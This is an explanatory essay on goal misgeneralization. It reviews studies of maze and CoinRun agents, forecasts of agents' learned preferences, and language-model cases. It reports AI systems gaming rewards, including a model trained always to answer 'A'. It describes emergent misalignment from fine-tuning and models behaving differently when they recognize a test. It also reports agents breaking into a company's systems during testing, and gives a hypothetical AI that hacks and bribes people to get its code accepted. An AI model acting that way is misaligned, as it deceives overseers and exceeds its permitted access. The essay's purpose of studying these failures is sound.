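A sceptic can accept all of these results and still say that the researchers have described habits as goals. Orseau and colleagues give an example in which a triangle moves along the walls of a gridworld. A rule that makes it turn whenever there is a wall ahead explains its path far better than the best mixture of goals does (a score of 20.1 against 45.6, where lower is better), even though the triangle may seem to want to avoid the walls.

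"Move right" could easily be a rule of this type. The agent had no memory, and jbkjr and Langosco suggested that training favoured this proxy because it is simple to express as actions. The corner maze is harder to explain this way. A mouse often has to go left or down first to reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, so no fixed direction describes what it does. The absence of planning also doesn't show that an agent has no goal, because AlphaGo's network is reactive too and a goal is still the useful way to describe what it does.

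The usual reply is that whether the agents were really pursuing goals doesn't matter for safety. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, argues that we ultimately care about behaviour, and that a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour later. He notes that an agent's "true internal goal" can't be observed directly and may not even be a coherent concept. So he would ask whether an agent's good behaviour carries over to other situations, which researchers can test. He still finds talk of goals useful, because an agent that tries to be safe and fails is significantly different from one that doesn't try.

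This reply works for harm that a habit can cause, since a competent habit that no longer suits the situation could do a lot of damage if the system controls something important. But the worry about decisive options is about a system that would find new means to its end, such as avoiding correction because correction would get in the way. Evidence of a habit gives no reason to expect this. The closest the small agents came was finding new routes through new mazes, using the same few moves they had practised in training. If they had only habits, the experiments support the claim that frontier systems may competently do the wrong thing where training left the choice open, but they give little support to the claim that such systems would scheme or seize opportunities to do it.

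Relying on behaviour alone avoids the argument about inner goals, but it makes prediction harder. Forecasting what a system would do with a decisive option requires a preference that stays the same across situations, and good performance on a task in one altered game does not establish that. Researchers would have to look for such a preference across many situations, as work on coherent preferences in maze agents did in 2026. The maze network of Mini and colleagues shows why. Someone could have concluded that it had learned the intended goal by testing it only with the cheese close by, or that it had not by testing it only with the cheese far away.

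## Can anyone predict which goal an agent will learn?

Shah and colleagues admit that their framework can't predict which goal training will produce. This makes the worry about latent goals hard to test, because no result could contradict a theory that allows every outcome.

Their framework does exclude goals that would have done badly in training, but it leaves the others open. In one of their invented examples, an assistant books flights for Alice by estimating how much she cares about cost, stops and flying at night. Both times it has seen her choose, she took a non-stop night flight over a cheaper flight with a stop. She therefore can't both like stops and dislike high prices. Her choices fit her real preferences, since she dislikes high prices and night flights but dislikes stops even more. They also fit a traveller who hates stops and enjoys expensive night flights. If the assistant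 settles on that second description, it books her the worst flight on offer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary reward maximization in reinforcement learning is vulnerable to goal misgeneralization if situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal are rare enough in training. A policy that pursues the proxy then loses so little reward that it is nearly optimal. The theorem shows when the failure can happen, but it does not predict which goal an agent will learn.

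### Does the simplest goal win?

Langosco and colleagues conjecture that training favours proxies that are simpler or more frequently satisfied, but this is easy to apply after the fact. Simplicity can explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. If the agent had gone for the coin instead, someone could have said that a bright round object is the simplest thing on the screen. Researchers can use the conjecture to make predictions only if they can measure simplicity before they see what the network learns.

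Researchers have tried to make a similar prediction for image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures in which shape, texture and colour could vary independently. They first tested how accurately a linear readout could recover each feature from the upper layers of untrained, randomly initialised networks. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the correct label equally well. The networks favoured features in the same order, colour over shape and shape over texture. Because the first measurement can be made before a network is trained, it could in principle be used to predict which feature the network will favour.

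Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, also found that networks relied mainly on colour. They trained three very different kinds of network on images in which every cue was a perfect guide to the label, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. On drawings of simple objects, all three kinds relied mostly on colour, and the ranking of cues was much the same across ten random starting points. Their explanation is that many more settings of a network's parameters can implement a cue with a short description, so training is more likely to arrive at one of those settings. Their estimates of each cue's complexity correlated well with how much the networks relied on it.

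In a test with strings of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks sometimes suppressed a feature that better predicted the label in favour of one that was easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease "availability" and gives a theoretical account in which it can outweigh how well a feature predicts the label. But a measure of availability can miss a shortcut that affects a network's predictions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports such a case on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, where the network learned the missed shortcut later than another one.

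All of this work concerns networks that label inputs. An agent has to act on what it sees. It is also often trained in several stages, and the earlier stages may affect what it learns later.

### Preferences of 298 maze agents

In May 2026, Brown and Young published the most direct attempt to forecast agents' goals. They trained 298 agents on 190 training pipelines, each a sequence of one or two tasks. In each task, the agent moved through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes and earned its reward by reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Objects in training were black, red or blue, and their shapes were cross, plus, diamond and ring. Some pipelines also included a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

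They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached the first, the second or neither. For these tests they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, so each agent faced 276 test environments.

To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system from chess. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

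P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Reaching neither object also counts as a competitor, with its score set to zero, so the agent would usually leave alone an object with a negative score.

Brown and Young fitted the Elo scores to three quarters of each agent's comparisons and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out comparisons, excluding near ties. This is good evidence that the agents had fairly consistent preferences, at least across random mazes containing two objects. But Elo scores leave out distance, which can change which of two things an agent goes for, as the maze network of Mini and colleagues showed. More importantly for forecasting, the scores were fitted to about 200 of each agent's choices, so their accuracy doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the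 agent's preferences from its training.

The agents' preferences did depend on their training in regular ways. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, while an agent trained only on the red cross did not. Across the two-stage pipelines, features that appeared only in the first goal still scored much higher than in otherwise matching pipelines that never included them.

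Learning one goal could also interfere with learning a later one. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a red object and then on a red cross, the second stage strengthened its preference for red, but the agent valued crosses much less than one trained on the red cross from the start. A plausible reason is that an agent that already pursues red things will reach the red cross and collect the reward, so training does little to teach it about crosses. Consistent with this, some agents' performance did not drop when the task changed, and in those cases the new goal shared a feature the agent had already learned to pursue.

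### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young propose forecasting these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them.

Each object is represented by φ, a list of ten entries for the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 for everything else. The value of an object to the simulated agent is

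v = φ · Sw

where S is a 10-by-10 table, the saliency matrix, that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. With one object in the maze, the probability that the agent goes for it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects, A and B, the probability of choosing A is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for choosing neither.

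The simulation then adjusts w step by step to increase

J = P + τ h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when P is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming completely certain, and τ sets its strength. The slope of J with respect to P is 1 − τv, so training on a single goal stops changing the simulated agent when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ.

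This gives a formula for the effect of one stage of training, provided that the stage runs to completion and has no distractor:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between what the goal should be worth and what it is already worth. The rest of the formula spreads that gap over the goal's features. Geometrically, this is a projection: training finds the setting of w closest to where it started, among all those that make the goal worth 1/τ. The next stage begins from that setting.

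For example, suppose S is the identity matrix, so features don't affect one another and the agent learns them all equally fast. Suppose also that every feature starts at 0 and 1/τ = 4. Training on a red cross has to close a gap of 4, so red and cross each gain 2. If the second stage uses a black cross, that object is already worth 2 because of its shape. The remaining gap is 2, so black and cross each gain 1.

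| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In a maze with a red ring worth 2 and a black ring worth 1, this agent chooses red e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, of the times it chooses a ring. Overall, it chooses the red ring 67% of the time, the black ring 24% and neither 9%. It prefers red even though its most recent training was on a black object. Reversing the order of the two training stages would reverse the preference.

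The example reproduces the main patterns that Brown and Young saw. Red keeps its value through the second stage, cross gets stronger because both goals share it, and black ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. If the two goals shared no feature, their order would make no difference in this example, and Brown and Young saw no strong effects of order in such cases either. They note that their method resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning in animals. That model explains "blocking", in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

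Brown and Young estimate S from the agents' choices rather than assuming it is the identity. They need only the entries on and above its diagonal, so S has 55 free numbers. Adding τ and a common starting value for w makes 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a fully trained goal was worth about 1.4 rather than 4. With that value, the preference for the red ring in the example would fall from 73% to about 59%.

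### How good the forecasts were

A model with 57 parameters could fit existing agents without predicting anything new, so Brown and Young also tested it on training pipelines left out of the fitting. In one test, they repeatedly held out a quarter of the pipelines. In another, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. They also fitted it to pipelines without distractors and predicted the results for pipelines with them.

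The table gives each test's loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. A perfect forecast would score zero.

| Forecast | Held-out quarter | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
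| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The one-stage to two-stage test is the most impressive. The model had no data on agents that already had one goal and then trained on another, yet its forecast had about half the loss of guessing. The forecast was also clearly better than one that used only the last stage of training, which shows that an agent's earlier goals matter.

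The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker. Ignoring the order raised the loss on the held-out quarter by only 0.0022, which is less than the standard error of either loss. Brown and Young accept that order explains a relatively small part of the variation in preferences. Most of the forecasting accuracy comes from knowing which features an agent trained on and how strongly this type of agent responds to each. Even a version with only 12 parameters, which ignored how features affect one another, had a loss of 0.1786 on the same data.

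The full method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of comparisons, excluding near ties, when its forecasts included the possibility of reaching neither object. Its accuracy falls to 79.03% when Brown and Young consider only the choice between the two objects, probably because this brings in more pairs where the agent seldom went for either one. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for Elo scores. Both figures for the full method come from agents it was fitted to, but overfitting is unlikely to have inflated them much, since the loss on all the data (0.1513) was almost the same as on the held-out quarter.

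The method got roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the best loss that any model of this general form could reach. That limit was 0.0921, which came from fitting a separate value for every object to each agent's observed choices.

These results partly answer the objection that claims about learned goals don't rule out any behaviour. The method predicts the probabilities of an agent's choices in mazes it has never seen, using only information about that agent's training, and those predictions could have been badly wrong. But they depend on 57 numbers that came from watching other agents of the same type, and the comparison of colour and shape gives a reason to doubt that those numbers are useful elsewhere.

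### Colour beats shape, and shape beats colour

Agents favoured colour over shape in the older Maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, but they generally favoured shape in Brown and Young's mazes. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature in Brown and Young's fitted model, and the ring and the plus also had stronger effects than any colour.

Even within their study, "shape beats colour" is only a rough summary. Red and blue had stronger effects than the diamond. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds. Black had a weak effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

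The older result is also less straightforward than it looks. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* re-examines it with more than 1,000 agents. In the original set-up, shrinking the picture to the agent's input size erased the red line about half the time, but the yellow gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that seemed to prefer the gem may often have had no line to choose. The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and the first agent they trained still went for the gem.

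The researchers traced much of the agents' preference for the yellow gem over the red line to the way computers store colour, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green can't see a red line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead. The researchers explained that these agents had learned to use the green channel, while agents that used the red channel still chose the gem. Which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary and could vary with the random seed.

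This suggests that the original agent's preference for colour depended partly on what it could detect, which reduces the conflict with Brown and Young but doesn't remove it. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the target. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because both objects are visible in that channel and only the line has the right shape. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

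Other differences between the set-ups might matter. Objects in the original Maze were often only a few pixels across, while Brown and Young drew each one in a 16-by-16-pixel square, which makes shape much easier to see. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler maze also had clearly visible shapes. The networks also had different designs. Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and cite earlier work in which such networks classified objects by shape rather than colour. But Hermann and Lampinen used convolutional networks too, and theirs favoured colour.

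The clash remains unexplained, and it shows the risk of carrying findings from one set-up to another. All of these small agents learned to navigate mazes from pictures, using the same reinforcement learning method, yet someone who applied "agents prefer colour" from the first experiment to Brown and Young's agents would usually have been wrong. Simplicity can't predict which goal an agent will learn unless someone measures it in advance, because otherwise one can call colour simpler in the first case and shape simpler in the second. Hermann and Lampinen's test on untrained networks would be a good candidate for this measurement. If it ranked colour first for the older maze network and shape first for the newer one, that would support Langosco and colleagues' conjecture much more strongly than any explanation made afterwards.

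Brown and Young's procedure may carry over better. In a new type of agent, researchers could estimate a new saliency matrix from a sample of training runs and use it to forecast the results of other runs. They would need to train many agents, observe their choices in unfamiliar situations, and know which features to include. Listing the features was easy in a maze where every object had one colour and one shape, but it would be much harder to list those that might matter to a language model.

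### What one seed per agent leaves out

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages of training. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of contributions from its features, which suits coloured shapes but may fail for goals with a more complicated structure. They say much longer training might make both salience and early goals less important. They want to understand how training in several stages shapes the values of frontier systems, and they present their method as a foundation for that work.

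They trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes in their pipelines partly make up for this, because similar pipelines act as repetitions of one another. That is reasonable for estimating average tendencies. But it doesn't show how much two identically trained agents would differ, so some of the remaining forecast error may be due to chance rather than a fault in the method.

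The average outcome is enough for some purposes, but a developer worried about a rare, serious failure needs to know about the exceptions. In the largest experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, with only the random seed changed between runs. Just one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A forecast of the usual result of this training would have been wrong about that agent and no other.

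## Does the problem shrink with more varied training or larger models?

The forecasts in the last section apply only to small maze agents. A trend would be more useful for reasoning about frontier AI. If goal misgeneralization becomes rarer with more varied training or larger networks, developers may be leaving behind the problem seen in the small experiments, but if it becomes more common, those experiments probably understate it. The evidence on variety is fairly good and mostly encouraging, but there is much less evidence on size.

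### How much variety fixed the agents

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of at the end of the level. When 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in testing, and more randomization helped further.

Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last part of the level and trained agents with wider and wider ranges. An agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A vast pool of levels with the coin always at the end had not helped, so the agents needed variety in the coin's position, the one feature that separated the coin from the end of the level. Longer episodes likewise fixed the failure in Monster Gridworld by adding the missing kind of variety, periods without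 monsters.

The location proxy in Maze was more persistent. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because these agents lost little reward by pursuing the wrong goal. When the cheese is always close to the corner, a mouse that heads there ends up near it, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

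*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures how much variety ordinary training needs. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. The researchers built three gridworld games. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze in one game and on a dish in the other. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish game. Training for much longer made the agents in the dish game only slightly more robust.

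The theorem from the last section explains why there can be a threshold. Suppose every level's score lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops when the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this agent, as when 1% of levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best score. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy lowers the score by more than 0.5 on each, the same agent will lose more than half of the available score.

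### Knowing what to vary

These results are comforting because a small share of unusual training levels was sometimes enough to fix the problem, without redesigning the agent, inspecting its network or correcting its reward. The agents also learned more than the particular exceptions they saw, as the one trained on the rightmost 20% shows. If frontier systems are similar, the great variety of their training might already remove many wrong goals.

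But in every case the researchers knew which feature to vary, because they had chosen the proxy in advance or had already watched an agent pursue it. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty, since a developer would have to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They point out that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers. One skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, and a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on which hospital an image came from.

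The CoinRun agent ran past the coin despite Procgen's endless new levels, which shows that a designer can provide a lot of variety and still miss the relevant kind. Langosco and colleagues leave open which kinds of variety best help an agent learn the intended goal.

A developer who knows which feature to vary must also be able to create situations where it varies and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy for the position of a coin. It is much harder for features of the world that Shah and colleagues describe as fixed during training, such as the absence of a major war. A simulated decisive option may also differ from a real one in ways that matter.

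### Learning from new levels without their rewards

Armstrong, who works at the company Aligned AI, and his colleagues (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) tried to avoid having to know the proxy in advance by using a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps without receiving reward information.

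ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two guesses about the reward, which were reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For a second agent, a person looked at an image representing each guess and picked the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels with that guess as its reward.

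The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with random coin positions.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | None | 55.5% |
| Standard training | None | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent | Images | 65.4% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | Images and one answer | 71.7% |

The first row is the baseline for touching the coin by accident. The standard agent beat it by only 3.6 percentage points, while the better ACE agent beat it by 16.2. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which the standard agent leaves the coin behind and keeps jumping against the wall at the end, while the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin.

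The paper says that ACE uses no new reward information. This is true of the prudent agent, but a person's answer adds one bit of information about the intended goal. The method also assumes that the agent can see the new kind of situation before it matters, that the intended goal is one of the guesses, and that a person can recognize that goal from an image. The first assumption is the most restrictive for latent goals, because the worry there is about situations the system hasn't encountered yet.

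Armstrong and colleagues hope that ACE could scale to a full solution, but this result offers little support for that because ACE is proprietary and the experiment covers a single game. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though some of those levels may have been too hard for it. The paper doesn't compare ACE with an agent trained with randomly placed coins, which would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

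### Searching for the levels where an agent does badly

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes another training method that doesn't require researchers to identify the proxy goal in advance. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the score it gets, so an agent with a wrong goal has high regret on the levels where that goal fails. Instead of drawing training levels from a fixed mix, the method uses an adversary, a procedure that searches for levels where the current agent has high regret, and trains the agent on them.

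In the ideal version, training minimizes the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels the adversary can find. By a second theorem, an agent within ε of this ideal loses at most ε on average after deployment, however the mix of levels changes. The proof idea is simple when the agent can see the whole level, because some policy then plays every level perfectly and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every mix, including one of only distinguishing levels.

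The researchers tested two practical versions. One stores training levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels to produce similar ones. Both need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The standard estimate was the highest score any version of the agent had achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact best score with a program that solved each level.

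Both methods were usually more robust than ordinary training. In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while both methods worked at 1% and some variants worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact scores avoided the failure in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. As the theory predicts, the adversary usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

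With the standard estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible score there was too low and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels. This limitation is serious because nobody can compute the best possible score for most real tasks. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, the methods could not find any unless the edits could create them.

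The theory assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward in those levels is reliable. The second assumption is much harder to meet for an assistant that advises people than for a mouse in a maze, because people may misjudge the assistant's behaviour in the unusual situations an adversary would choose. The paper argues that the approach should improve with AI capabilities, since a more capable adversary would be better at finding rare situations where an agent fails. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

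### No curve for size

In 2022, Shah and colleagues asked for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. There still seems to be no published study that trains models of increasing size on the same ambiguous task and measures how often they learn the proxy. Brown and Young, who carried out the most systematic recent study, used networks of only one size. A small scaling study would take little compute. Someone could train CoinRun agents of several sizes, with the same share of levels with randomly placed coins, and count how many run past the coin. But these agents would still be far smaller than frontier systems.

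The closest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the training examples are themselves harmful, but it also involves a model learning something broader than its training required. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained versions of each open model on secure and insecure code, had them complete 240 neutral sentences, and used another model to score the answers.

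Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment from fine-tuning (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Only two open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds. This is weak evidence for a threshold above 200 billion parameters because it comes from so few models, and the base version of the 671-billion-parameter model showed a significant effect with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though not significantly. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoided misalignment in 5 of the 7 affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the progress on the coding task.

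Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. A misgeneralized goal should also appear as bias, because the model would consistently pursue the wrong thing.

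Models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that increase was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a simple mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

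This is some evidence against the worry about latent goals, but it doesn't measure goal misgeneralization. The networks learned from a program that was already pursuing the right objective, and the test didn't separate that objective from a proxy. Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias could come to make up most of the error if the training objective is poorly specified. Incoherence is the share of the error that isn't bias, so it is a poor measure of how often a model consistently does the wrong thing. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.5, of which 0.3 is bias, and a large one has an error of 0.1, of which 0.02 is bias. Incoherence has risen from 40% to 80%, although the large model has less total error and less bias. A rare but disastrous consistent failure would hardly affect the total error or the incoherence.

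### What greater capability might change

There is a good argument that larger models will learn the intended goal more often. Shah and colleagues note that larger models, more data and more computation often make systems more robust. A language model has also read a lot about what people want, while the CoinRun agent could not have known that game designers usually want players to collect coins. When several goals fit a training task, this background knowledge could make the intended one easier to learn than a strange proxy.

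*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports part of this argument. It describes training four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same worked mathematics solutions. The largest model improved across many other subjects, while the smallest gained little or got worse. The paper interprets this to mean that more capable models are more likely to learn reasoning that transfers, while weaker ones tend to imitate the surface form of the examples.

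But this is evidence about skills, and goal misgeneralization also requires skills that transfer. Knowing what people want doesn't guarantee pursuing it. In the restaurant example, Alice's assistant may know that she prefers a video call and still book a restaurant.

More varied training may work less well for more capable models, because they can more easily tell training tasks from real ones. Variety worked in CoinRun because what the agents learned from a few unusual levels carried over to the rest. A model that notices more differences between situations could learn the intended behaviour for the varied training tasks and behave differently in situations that don't resemble them. It would earn the same reward in training as a model that behaved as intended everywhere. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave as intended in tests and differently elsewhere.

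Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to models whose fine-tuning they had stopped early. The 671-billion-parameter model behaved no worse than the version trained on secure code. But the 235-billion-parameter model behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, even though it had looked aligned on the ordinary test. So a fix that works on one set of questions may leave bad behaviour that other questions can bring out, and whether it does can differ between large models.

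Greater capability can also change an AI's situation by giving it new options. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI programmer that has learned the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code. While it can only write code, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so its goal looks right. Once it is skilled enough to break into other computers and steal money, it can bribe people to click. They consider the story quite implausible as written, but the mechanism is the same as in Tree Gridworld, where the agent's goal looked fine until its skill grew.

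## Has the same pattern appeared in language models and frontier agents?

The AI programmer that Shah and colleagues imagined in 2022 broke into other computers so that people would accept its code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, while they were trying to pass the test. Language models have also failed in laboratory experiments in ways that resemble CoinRun. To count as goal misgeneralization, a failure has to pass three tests:

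- The reward test: training rewarded only what the designers wanted. Otherwise the fault may lie in the reward.
- The skills test: the system keeps its skills in the new situation, including those it would need to do what the designers intended.
- The goal test: the system's behaviour in the new situation fits some other goal, which it pursues coherently and well.

The CoinRun agent passes all three tests. Language models are harder to judge, mainly because of the reward test. The reward in CoinRun was a single rule that anyone can check, but a frontier system goes through several stages of training and could have learned an unwanted behavior at any of them.

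### Gopher and InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asks the computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknown variables, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for their values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but it still responded with a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8.

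Gopher passes the reward test if the ten examples, all of them correct, stand in for a reward. It passes the skills test because it did the sum. It is less clear that it passes the goal test. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But language models continue patterns in text, and in all ten examples the computer began with a question, so copying the pattern predicts Gopher's behaviour just as well as having that goal. The behaviour also came from a prompt and not from training, so it is weak evidence about the goals that training produces.

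Shah and colleagues also proposed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as a possible case. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that it had mostly seen innocent questions in training, for which an informative answer was always the right one, so it may have learned to give informative answers even when they would do harm.

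It is unclear whether this example passes the reward test. OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the advice on shoplifting. In that case the model did what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy because the raters disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. If a developer can only guess which answers training rewarded, outsiders will usually find it even harder to tell.

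### A model that learned to answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) avoided this uncertainty by building a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the models for choosing the correct option and using the required format, but not for the quality of their reasoning. The correct option was always A for some models, while its position was shuffled for others. They then tested both groups on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

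Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored about 67% on this test after training with shuffled options and 26% after training with A always correct. In the second case it chose A 99% of the time, and choosing A every time would score about 25%. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after the first kind of training and 31% after the second.

Many of these models could still do the mathematics. In one test question, a model had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It calculated the correct difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong one. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the table gives the resulting shares. The last column gives the shares after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

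| Model | Shuffled options | A always correct | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The judge's figures were probably too high. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 29% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Both measures still show a large rise from training with A always correct.

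The models that learned the shortcut pass the reward test, because every rewarded answer was correct. The ones that reasoned well and then chose A also pass the skills test. But choosing the letter A takes no skill, so it isn't the kind of non-trivial task that Shah and colleagues require of a goal, and it is even more like a habit than "move right" was.

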